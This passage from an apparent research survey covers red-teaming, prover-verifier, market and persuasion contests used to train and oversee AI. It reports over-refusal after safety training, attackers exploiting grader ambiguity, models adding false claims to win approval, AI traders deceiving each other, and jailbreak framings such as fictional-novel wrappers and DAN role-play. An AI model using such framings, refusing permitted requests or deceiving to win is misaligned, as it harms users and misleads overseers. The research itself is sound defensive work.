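Hammond and Adam-Day compared several such schemes on computer programs, using GPT-4o as prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as verifier. For each programming problem, they took two human solutions and planted a subtle bug in one. Their verifiers, too, learned from labelled examples. All the schemes did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from letting the verifier question one prover, or two provers separately, over several rounds. Debate gained less on average. But when the researchers sometimes replaced the verifier's guesses with the true labels during training,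 debate did particularly well at reducing the number of programs the verifier always misjudged.

Without labels, the difference between the two roles disappears. If a developer used the verifier's own verdicts as the answer key, any false solution the verifier accepted would count as correct. Training would then reward the helpful prover for that solution and give it to the verifier as a correct example, reinforcing the error the game was supposed to remove.

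Kirchner and colleagues suggest training models on problems with known answers, in the hope that they will also write checkable solutions to problems without known answers. They used only one kind of problem, so they could not test this. Results from Roytburg and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. Weak models were better at detecting errors in mathematics when the reasoning came from a model whose work they could easily continue. For graduate-level science, this relationship vanished after accounting for length, probably because the weak models lacked the facts they needed to check the claims.

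Planting errors, as Hammond and Adam-Day did and as Juneja and colleagues did, can supply labels for work that has no simple numerical answer. An overseer could take an analysis that experts have already checked, have a model insert a flaw, and train a verifier to find it. This still requires some analyses known to be sound, and the planted flaws may differ from the mistakes that a capable model would make, or hide, in work that nobody has checked.

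## Red teaming and the narrowing of attacks

Red teaming depends less on an answer key than prover-verifier games do. A program can often check whether an attack worked, for instance by searching the defender's output for a secret it had to keep, so the attacker's reward is fairly reliable. But an attacker rewarded for every success may exploit one weakness thousands of times, while the developer wants to learn about as many weaknesses as possible.

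### What a red team should produce

A good red team finds failures that are new, real and useful for repair. A failure is real if an attacker could cause it in practice and the defender actually did something wrong. Wallace and colleagues describe successes that don't meet this standard. In one task, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. Their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases. In other tasks, the developers reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the defender to translate it, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

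A failure is useful for repair if training on it also protects the defender against related attacks. If an attack depends on one odd phrase, the defender may learn only to ignore that phrase. The failure should also be new, since finding the same one again adds little.

### Why copies earn the full reward

A common way to train an attacker is to have it write a group of attacks on the same goal and compare each attack's reward with the group's average. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used groups of 16 attacks and gave each attack a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

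Suppose four of the 16 attacks succeed, three by a familiar trick and one by a new idea. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a training weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The new idea gets the same weight as each use of the familiar trick, so the trick receives three times as much reinforcement in total and will probably fill more of the next group.

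New ideas are also riskier. If the familiar trick works 60% of the time and an untested idea works 10% of the time, the attacker earns six times as much on average by repeating the trick, and the reward for each success doesn't shrink with repetition.

A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for this effect in the records of three training runs. In all 72 rounds, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole. This fits the explanation that rewarding only success narrows the attacks, but Tava did not change the reward to test it.

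An attacker no longer gains from repeating an attack if the defender learns to resist it. Developers can also train the attacker against several defenders with different weaknesses, or give it extra reward for new kinds of attack.

### Why the defender needs credit for helping

A defender that receives only harmful requests can win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues prevent this in Self-RedTeam, a self-play method in which one model plays both attacker and defender, by including harmless requests. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make it harder for the defender to judge. The game is zero-sum. The defender gains one amount if its response is harmless and loses that amount otherwise. It also gains a second amount if it correctly chose whether to refuse, and loses that amount if it did not.

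The table sets both amounts to 1 and leaves out smaller rewards, such as the one for correct formatting.

| Defender's behaviour | Score on a harmful request | Score on a harmless request | Average for an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers everything | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If every request were harmful, refusing everything would score as well as good judgment. With an even mix, it scores half as much.

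Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, a different safety method from Self-RedTeam, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In a test of excessive refusal, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the share was about 95%.

The attacker needs a similar constraint, because it could win easily by changing what the request asks for. Self-RedTeam therefore rewards it for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alone against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewrites still met this condition late in training.

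In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also made half of the defender's training requests harmless and scored its answers to them for relevance and detail. Their method, AdvGRPO, kept the defender from refusing everything but left it somewhat overcautious. After training against the stronger of two attackers, the defender answered 88.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 99.2%.

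### Whether an adapting defender keeps attacks varied

Studies have reached different results on whether self-play keeps attacks varied.

Liu and colleagues found that joint training made the attacks more varied. They measured how similar the attacks were in meaning and had GPT-4o sort them into 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With joint training, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics, a count that gives little weight to rare ones, was 4.6 instead of 1.9.

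Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary self-play runs for GPT-Red that an attacker facing only one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report a collapse, but their detailed measurements come from attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1 defender. These attackers almost always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

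Tava's first study measured the narrowing over time. A sentence encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar meanings lay close together. Tava then divided the average distance between attacks on the same goal by the average for the untrained attacker, so 100% means the attacker has kept all its initial variety. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the attackers in the three runs had kept 61% to 63%. Meanwhile, the share of goals that the attacker achieved on its first attempt against the original defender rose from at most 4% to 58–85%.

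| Study | Attacker and defender | Length of training | Measure of variety | Defender's robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 model in both roles | 200 steps | Similarity in meaning, number of tactics | Success of one adaptive attack method falls from 21.8% to 10.8% (largest model) |
| Wallace and colleagues | Attacker based on GPT-5.5, many GPT defenders | About as much computing as recent GPT-5 models' reinforcement learning | Whether attacks on one defender work on others | GPT-5.6 resists 95.9% of a hard class of attack, GPT-5.1 only 5.2% |
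| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Qwen2.5 attacker (7 or 14 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 defender (7 billion) | Up to 500 steps, with variety measured after 200 steps against GPT-4.1 | Shared wording, similarity in meaning | Success of attacks in the WildJailbreak collection falls from 85.9% to 21.2% |
| Tava, both studies | Qwen2.5 attacker (14 billion), Phi-4-mini defender | 24 attacker updates, up to 12 defender updates | Spread of attacks on one goal, compared with the untrained attacker | No clear gain |

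### Delay without prevention

Tava's second study compared a defender that learned with one that stayed frozen. In a third run, the defender learned and the attacker's learning rate was halved. The percentages are the share of its initial variety that the attacker kept.

| | Frozen defender | Learning defender | Learning defender, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 attacker updates | 50% | 89% | 99% |
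| After 24 attacker updates | 52% | 55% | 71% |
| First falls below 75% | Update 10 | Update 16 | Update 19 |

The learning defender delayed the narrowing of attacks by about six updates but did not prevent it. Its measured benefit depends heavily on when training stops. At update 8, the attacker facing the learning defender was more varied than it had been before training. At update 12, it was 80% more varied than the attacker facing the frozen defender, but by update 24 the difference had shrunk to 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

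The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues' figure of 17.8% comes from comparing two trained attackers, while Tava compares each attacker with the same attacker before training. Joint training can keep attacks more varied than training the attacker alone does, and still leave them less varied than they were before training.

The defenders also adapted to different degrees. In Self-RedTeam, both roles learned at every step and the attacker's success declined. Tava updated the defender only after every second attacker update, using about 12 small steps each time, compared with up to 64 for each attacker update. Late in training, 57% to 65% of attacks still worked against the learning defender, about the same as against the frozen one. In the first half of training, an attack that resembled an earlier success was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to work than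 other attacks, and defender updates did not noticeably reduce this advantage. Because familiar attacks kept working, training put little pressure on the attacker to abandon them.

This difference in defender training probably best explains the different results, but neither study tested it directly. The slower attacker kept more variety, which might suggest that a relatively stronger defender helps. But it was also less successful, and at similar levels of success it was less varied than the faster attacker facing a learning defender.

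Tava's numbers are also uncertain. Each condition had only one run, and after the second update, two runs whose settings had been identical until then differed by 16 percentage points. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar encodings. Adjusting for length raises the final figure from 55% to 68% for the learning defender and from 52% to 57% for the frozen one.

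The collapse in OpenAI's runs with a single defender is harder to reconcile with Self-RedTeam, since Wallace and colleagues give no figures for it.

### Facing many defenders

To solve this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to particular kinds of attack. A trick that beats only three of nine defenders earns a reward a third of the time. The attacker can do better by finding out which defender it faces, which GPT-Red can do because it is allowed to test drafts on the defender before submitting its final attack.

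In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many worked less well, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses particular to each defender. All nine defenders were frozen, which shows that reusing an attack can stop being useful even if no defender learns. But this depends on the defenders having different weaknesses, because an attack that beats all nine can be reused every time.

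### Paying for novelty

A developer could instead reward novelty directly. For example, successful attacks of the same kind could split a reward of 1. In the group with three copies and one new idea, each copy would earn a third and the new idea would earn the full amount. It is hard to decide which attacks are of the same kind, because the attacker will look for the easiest change that counts as new.

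Bullwinkel and colleagues tried giving the attacker a simple bonus for unpredictable word choices. The average distance in meaning between attacks rose from 0.30 to 0.34, and attacks shared less wording, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The researchers read the attacks and found mostly superficial variety. The attacker used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. A second method, which kept word choice unpredictable without a bonus, preserved the success rate but left variety unchanged.

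Measures of wording can miss the narrowing entirely. In Tava's second study, attacks on the same goal shared very few three-word sequences, and this overlap barely changed during training. But the average distance in meaning between attacks fell by almost half when the defender was learning, and by the end more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. A novelty reward based on three-word sequences would have detected almost none of this.

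Counting tactics has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a loss of variety within each family of tactics. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the attacker used broad families of tactics more evenly as training progressed, but the attacks within each family became more alike.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model (2026)* describes a reward for attacks that differ in meaning from a set of reference attacks. The reward helped overall, but under some settings training collapsed and attacks almost never succeeded, which the researchers could not explain. The novelty reward may have outweighed the reward for success, which was only 0.2, so that a novel attack could score higher than a familiar one even if only the familiar one succeeded. Giving the novelty reward only to successful attacks would remove that incentive.

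### Useful and circular arms races

Variety in attacks is valuable only if it makes the defender safer. Suppose there are three kinds of attack, and a defender that learns to resist one kind loses its resistance to another. The attacker can switch to the second kind, then the third, then back to the first, which works again. Each side keeps learning to beat its current opponent, but after a thousand rounds the defender is no safer than at the start. In a useful arms race, the defender keeps what it has learned and can also resist attackers it has never met.

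Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender is safe against every prompt. If some prompt made the defender misbehave, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would then do better by always refusing. The theorem assumes that the reward model's outputs are correct. It does not show that training will reach the equilibrium, and training won't reach it if the two models keep cycling through strategies in response to each other.

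Researchers can detect a circular race by saving copies of both models throughout training and testing every attacker against every defender. If the race is circular, the latest attacker will do worse than an earlier one against some of the defenders. Wallace and colleagues found that later attackers were almost always better against all the saved defenders, old and new. When they trained only the attacker, it became better against its own opponent but worse against others.

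This test gives good evidence that the attacker gained general skill, but weaker evidence about the defender's safety, because every opponent came from the same training run.

### Tests with unfamiliar attacks

For a harder test of GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on some datasets, and on all of agentic coding, that they had withheld from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89% in one.

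GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection from a 2025 competition between human red-teamers, after the researchers corrected one grading error. But the red-teamers wrote those attacks for other models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios and succeeded less than 4% of the time, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Neither result shows how GPT-5.6 would perform against an unfamiliar attacker that adapts to it.

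Liu and colleagues did run such a test, using three attack methods that played no part in training. For their largest model, the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites a prompt in response to the defender's answers, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which improves prompts by repeated mutation and selection, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns, still achieved 33 of its 50 goals, compared with 38 before. Self-play had made the defender more resistant to attacks it had not trained against, but it helped much less against the multi-turn attack.

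AdvGRPO produced a more uneven defender. After the defender trained against the stronger attacker, attacks in the WildGuardTest collection succeeded 1.7% of the time, down from 23.7%. For DAN, a collection of prompts that ask the model to play a character without restrictions, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference. They stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because they expected further training to overfit the defender to that attacker's few tactics.

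Comparing Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks shows what the adapting attacker contributes. Liu and colleagues recommend a version of Self-RedTeam that also trains the model on ordinary conversation. For the largest model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against this version and 50.5% of the time against the defender trained on fixed attacks, but the training requests also came from WildJailbreak. DAN attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both, 10.6% for Self-RedTeam and 10.4% for the other defender. Without the conversation training, Self-RedTeam was clearly better on DAN too, at 4.0% against 12.2%, but both defenders became much worse at following ordinary instructions.

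## Markets, leaderboards and competition for approval

A red-teaming attacker can earn the full reward for a trick that has already worked many times, but a trader in a prediction market gains nothing by repeating what the price already reflects. Whether this makes the traders' effort informative depends on what determines their payout, which may be an observed outcome, a judge's final opinion or an audience's approval.

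### Paying for changes to a forecast

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, designed a market that works with one trader or with thousands. The price is the current forecast, and anyone may change it. After the outcome becomes known, each change earns

ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened),

multiplied by whatever stake the organiser has chosen.

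Suppose one trader moves the price of a claim from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second trader moves it back to 0.5. If the claim is true, the first trader earns ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and the second loses the same amount. The organiser pays nothing overall because the price ended where it started.

The rule also rewards people for correcting errors. If someone pushes the price of this true claim from 0.5 down to 0.2, they lose 0.92. The next trader can earn 1.39 by raising it from 0.2 to 0.8. Their combined payment is 0.47, the same as one trader would receive for moving the price directly from 0.5 to 0.8.

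Exaggerating lowers a trader's expected earnings. A trader who thinks the claim is 80% likely expects to earn 0.19 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8, but only 0.15 by moving it to 0.9. Moving it only to 0.7 would also earn less, 0.17 on average.

The organiser's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts. If the first forecast is 0.5, the cost can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however many people trade. Hanson also shows that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on event A given event B doesn't change the probability of B. A statistician could therefore bet that a conclusion follows if the data are sound, without changing the price of the claim that they are sound. This would suit long arguments in which different traders understand different steps, although the prices may become infeasible to calculate when many claims are linked.

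Betting markets have a good record when outcomes are known. Hanson cites markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts in six of eight cases, and election markets in Iowa that were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a trader's skill, however. The trader who correctly thinks a claim is 80% likely still loses 0.92 one time in five. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores an AI forecaster by how much lower its squared error is than the market's. If the market's probability is 60%, the forecaster's is 80% and the event happens, the improvement is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. The paper calculates that detecting an average improvement of 0.02 with 80% reliability takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and that an improvement of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

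Trading profit is a poorer measure, because it also depends on timing, the size of each bet and the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six AI models traded real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on one exchange, while losses on another averaged 1.1%.

### Racing to know first

A scoring rule limits what the organiser pays but not what the traders spend. Suppose evidence costs 0.20 to find and earns 0.47 for the first trader to use it. If two traders both search and each has an even chance of trading first, each expects to earn about 0.24. That is more than the 0.20 cost, so both have a reason to search. Together they spend 0.40 on evidence that one of them could have found for 0.20.

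Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that information can make one person rich without benefiting anyone else. In a numerical example, every person will have 200 units of corn next year if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to corn in either kind of year. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5.

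A person who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell their claims to bad-year corn for 40 and buy 133 more units of good-year corn. They end up with 333 units instead of 200, and other people have 133 fewer. If everyone hears the news at once, prices change but nobody gains, because each person still has 200 units. Money spent on getting the news early is therefore wasted for the community as a whole.

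Early information is useful when people can act on it. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn today to produce 2.5 more next year. They must choose whether to prepare for a good year or a bad one, and they get the extra corn only if that year comes. At the original prices, everyone prepares for a bad year because bad-year corn is worth more. If they all learn that the year will be good, they switch and have more to eat. But someone who learns this secretly still prepares for a bad year, because they can sell their worthless claims to bad-year corn to people who don't know. They profit without producing the corn that people will need.

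Racing for information is extreme in financial markets. When a price changes on one exchange, firms compete to trade on another before its prices adjust. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributed this competition to exchanges handling orders one at a time, and proposed batching orders at short intervals so that a tiny speed advantage would matter less. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found that an average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but estimated that races in the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year in total. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of race wins and losses. Like Krueger's figures for import licences, the $5 billion measures the value of the prize, not what firms spend to win it.

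Getting an answer a millisecond sooner would rarely help someone overseeing an AI system. When a test result is due tomorrow, a prediction today is worth paying for only if the overseer can use the extra day, for instance to postpone a release.

### How well AI traders pool information

A market can also fail if its traders cannot work out what other traders know. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with language models trading under the logarithmic rule. In each market, three traders took turns trading over three, six or nine rounds. Three yes-or-no facts determined the answer to the market's question. Each trader knew some of these facts, and together the traders knew enough to answer with certainty.

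In the easiest version, the answer was yes if at least two of the facts were yes. A trader who knows that one fact is yes should set the price to 0.75. The next trader, who knows that another fact is yes, can infer the first trader's fact from that price and raise it to 1.

In the hardest version, each trader knew two of the three facts, and the answer was yes only if exactly two facts were yes. All three were yes, so the answer was no. The first trader saw two yeses, could not tell whether the third fact was also yes, and should have set the price to 0.5. The second trader was equally unsure and should have left it there. The third trader had to infer from the unchanged price that the fact they couldn't see was yes. If it had been no, the second trader would have known the answer and changed the price.

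In theory, rational traders pool their information in every equilibrium of all four versions that Galanis used. The first experiment ran 1,772 markets with eight models. The median probability assigned to the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in the next and 0.5 in the hardest. In the hardest version, the average squared error was 0.43. A market that stayed at 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so trading often made the forecast worse.

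In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models then available. They pooled information more often than the earlier models in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. In the hardest version, the earlier models had produced confident wrong prices, whereas the newer ones produced prices near 0.5. This is still an improvement for an overseer, who can do more harm by acting on a confident wrong forecast than on an uncertain one.

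Letting the models post public comments did not improve accuracy. In 99% of markets, the models' comments were on average shorter than their private reasoning and differed from it in meaning. A trader has a reason to keep quiet before trading, because anyone who hears a useful fact can trade on it first. But the models timed their silence poorly, revealing more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market lasted nine rounds, as if it were going to end earlier.

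Galanis gave another set of traders a summary of which conditions had affected accuracy and profit in earlier markets. The summary did not make prices more accurate, but the traders deceived each other more in their comments. None of the models was trained on its profits, so the experiments measured whether the models could reason from prices, not what they would learn from being rewarded for profit over thousands of trades.

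### When nobody observes the outcome

Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge of something everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather, from discovery of something that may stay hidden unless somebody investigates, such as a property of a material. This creates a difficulty for overseers, because markets can easily settle bets about events that everyone will see, but an overseer often wants to discover something that may otherwise stay unknown, such as a flaw in an AI system's research or a hidden goal.

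If nobody ever learns whether a claim is true, the organiser cannot calculate the payments. The organiser could base them on a judge's verdict instead, but traders would then forecast the verdict. Suppose a trader knows that a claim is false and that the judge will nevertheless accept it 90% of the time. The trader earns 0.37 on average by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 and loses 1.39 on average by moving it to 0.1, even though 0.1 is much closer to the truth.

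### When a judge's final opinion settles the market

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes making a judge's opinion the explicit target. One model, the predictor, estimates what a human judge will think of a claim after hearing all the arguments. Another model, the adversary, looks for the argument that will change this estimate most. The predictor then revises its estimate and the adversary tries again, until the estimate stops changing or they reach a round limit. Training rewards the predictor for accurately predicting the judge's final opinion and the adversary for the size of each shift. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

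Unlike a market scoring rule, Hubinger's scheme pays the adversary for moving the predictor's estimate in either direction. If an argument raises the estimate from 50% to 80% and a rebuttal brings it back to 50%, the adversary is paid for both moves. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the gain and loss would cancel out. The predictor can prevent this in Hubinger's scheme by learning to account for the rebuttal in advance. Its estimate then stays at 50% after the first argument, and the adversary earns nothing from either the argument or the rebuttal.

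A patient adversary might still hold information back. For example, it could first use a misleading argument to lower the estimate from 50% to 20%, then present good evidence that raises it to 80%. The two shifts add up to 90 points, compared with 30 if it had presented the good evidence at the start. Hubinger worried that an adversary would release its information in small pieces, so he required both models to be myopic, meaning that each considers only the reward for its current step. He hoped to use the predictor's answers to help a person check whether either model was planning further ahead.

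A judge's final estimate may be false even if no argument can move it. Hubinger acknowledged that a judge might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. To make lying riskier, Hubinger suggested keeping a copy of the adversary from each step, so that the adversary could question earlier copies and inspect their reasoning. Exposing an old lie would shift the judge's estimate substantially and earn the adversary a large reward. This would help only with lies that the adversary can detect and explain to the judge.

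According to a comment on Hubinger's post, market making also requires more work from the judge than debate does. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. Debaters can keep halving the disputed part of the list, as in the prime-counting example, and after about ten steps they reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the judge has to reach the answer from the arguments alone, which takes about a thousand additions.

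The judge could avoid this work by accepting the predictor's answers to smaller questions, such as the sum of each half. But the judge cannot check those answers, and wrong answers can support each other. For example, the predictor might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by claiming that 2 + 5 = 8, then justify that claim by repeating the subtraction.

### A test of market making with one model

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes showed that language models could play the two roles, but did not implement the training. In November 2025, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a larger test in *From Competition to Coordination*, again without training the models. A market maker answered a question with a probability and reasons. A trader then wrote an argument to shift the probability as far as possible, and the market maker answered again. The exchange ended after ten answers, or when the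 last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the market maker's last answer was than its first, averaged over each family of models.

| Model family | Common misconceptions | Everyday dilemmas | General knowledge | Common-sense morality | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
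| Qwen (7 models) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

The averages don't show the large differences between models. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The largest Llama model gained 17 points on common misconceptions, but the other three gained only 1 point on average.

Gho and colleagues used the same model as both market maker and trader in every trial, and they assumed that both would participate in good faith, even though the trader's instructions gave it a reason to mislead. No separate judge took part, so the market maker was revising its own opinion instead of predicting somebody else's. To be useful for oversight, market making has to work when the trader is stronger than the market maker and willing to deceive it, and this experiment did not test that case.

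Some of the improvement may also come from extra computation, because the comparison was with the market maker's first answer. And a market could stop without settling the question, since probabilities of 45%, 55% and 62% are close enough to count as agreement but fall on both sides of 50%.

### Competing for an audience

In advertising, politics and social media, the reward usually depends on what an audience likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what language models learn from competing for an audience's approval. They had models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one.

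El and Zou then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write more like the winners. One method, rejection fine-tuning, used only the message most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both messages. GPT-4o compared the messages with the original descriptions, biographies and articles to look for false claims and other harmful content.

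The table gives the results of training with text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
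| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training the Llama model. Rejection fine-tuning raised its win rate by 6.3 percentage points and its rate of misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback raised the win rate by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%. Because the starting rate was small, the 14.0% increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence, because false claims almost tripled as its win rate rose by 7.5 points.

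The false claims were often minor details that made a message more vivid. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the article had reported at least 78. The models made these errors even though they were told to stay truthful. The audience judged only the messages, so a made-up detail could help a message win as easily as a true one.

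One comparison suggests that much of the models' effort only improved their standing relative to competitors. When the two trained versions of Llama competed in the sales task, the one trained with text feedback won 50.5% of the time. It had almost none of the roughly 6-point advantage it held over the untrained model, but both trained versions still misled customers slightly more often than the untrained one. If every seller trained its model this way, none would gain much of an advantage, and customers would read more false claims.

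Competition for approval did not always make the models less truthful. Under both training methods, Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer false claims. The effect therefore depends on what each model learns to do to please its audience.

El and Zou also tested the sales result with people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The persuasive advantage therefore carried over to human readers in that task. The comparisons did not measure how often real customers would be deceived, or whether they would stop buying from a seller that had misled them before.

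### Entering many models and publishing the best score

Developers compete directly for users' approval on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that scores and ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries. In the paper's most extreme case, one company tested 27 private versions before a release.

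Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result, even if the versions are identical. Suppose ten identical copies are tested and chance in the voting typically shifts each score by about 10 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. The best score rises further if the versions differ in how well they suit the voters. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In experiments on the real site, submitting several versions also gave an advantage, even when they were identical or differed only slightly.

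The site's operators rejected the study's conclusions, arguing in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, since a lucky score should fall once more people vote. But new votes from the same kind of audience will not correct the score of a model that developers have tuned to that audience's tastes. According to The Decoder, the operators considered such tuning good if it helps models satisfy millions of people. That is reasonable if the leaderboard measures how much people like a model, but an overseer also needs to know whether the model's answers are correct.

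The difference became visible in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, customised for human preference, on LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version Meta released to the public gave shorter answers, without the emojis and expressive style that voters had seen. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site.

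Arena has since tightened its rules. Under a policy updated in April 2026, it requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is identical to the one they will release. The public must get access to the model within two weeks of the score's publication. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the model again. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires developers to give the site access to the model for at least 30 days.

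These rules make it harder to earn a score with one model and sell another. They do less to prevent selection, because the operators responded to the study by promising to let every developer, not just a favoured few, test several versions before release. A developer can still release the version that voters like best, even if another gave more accurate answers.

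## Choosing contest rules and testing whether they pay

Arena's operators tightened their rules after a developer took advantage of the old ones. An overseer who sets up a contest between AI systems can choose many of its rules in advance, including how much the contestants may say, what they earn, how many take part and who speaks first. The effects of some of these choices are hard to predict, so the overseer also needs a way to test them.

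### Capping effort

A word limit kept the critic from overwhelming the judge in Google DeepMind's debate training. But limits can also increase total effort. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, proved that capping each contestant's spending can raise total spending in an all-pay auction, where even the losers pay their bids.

Suppose two lobbyists value a political favour at 100 and 50. Without a cap, they spend 37.5 between them on average, as in the earlier auction, and the weaker one often stays out. A cap of 24 stops the stronger lobbyist from outbidding the other. Both now bid 24 and each wins half the time, so the weaker one makes an average profit of 1 and has no reason to stay out. Their total spending rises to 48, and the stronger lobbyist's chance of winning falls from 75% to 50%.

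If the two lobbyists value the prize at *v*₁ and *v*₂, with *v*₁ the larger, a cap *m* raises total spending when

*v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/(4*v*₁) < *m* < *v*₂/2.

In the example, this means any cap between 18.75 and 25. A lower cap reduces spending, and one between 25 and 50 leaves the average total unchanged. A low cap can also attract more contestants. If a third lobbyist values the favour at 48, only the top two bid when there is no cap. Under a cap of 15, all three bid 15, for a total of 45. Two lobbyists under the same cap would spend only 30.

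When the rivals value the prize equally, the two ends of the range coincide, so no cap can raise spending. A limit on two copies of one model with equal rewards should therefore not raise spending. For unequal contests, *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest but always lowers the spending expected when the government sets the cap. A developer who chooses one limit for thousands of debates is in a similar position to the government.

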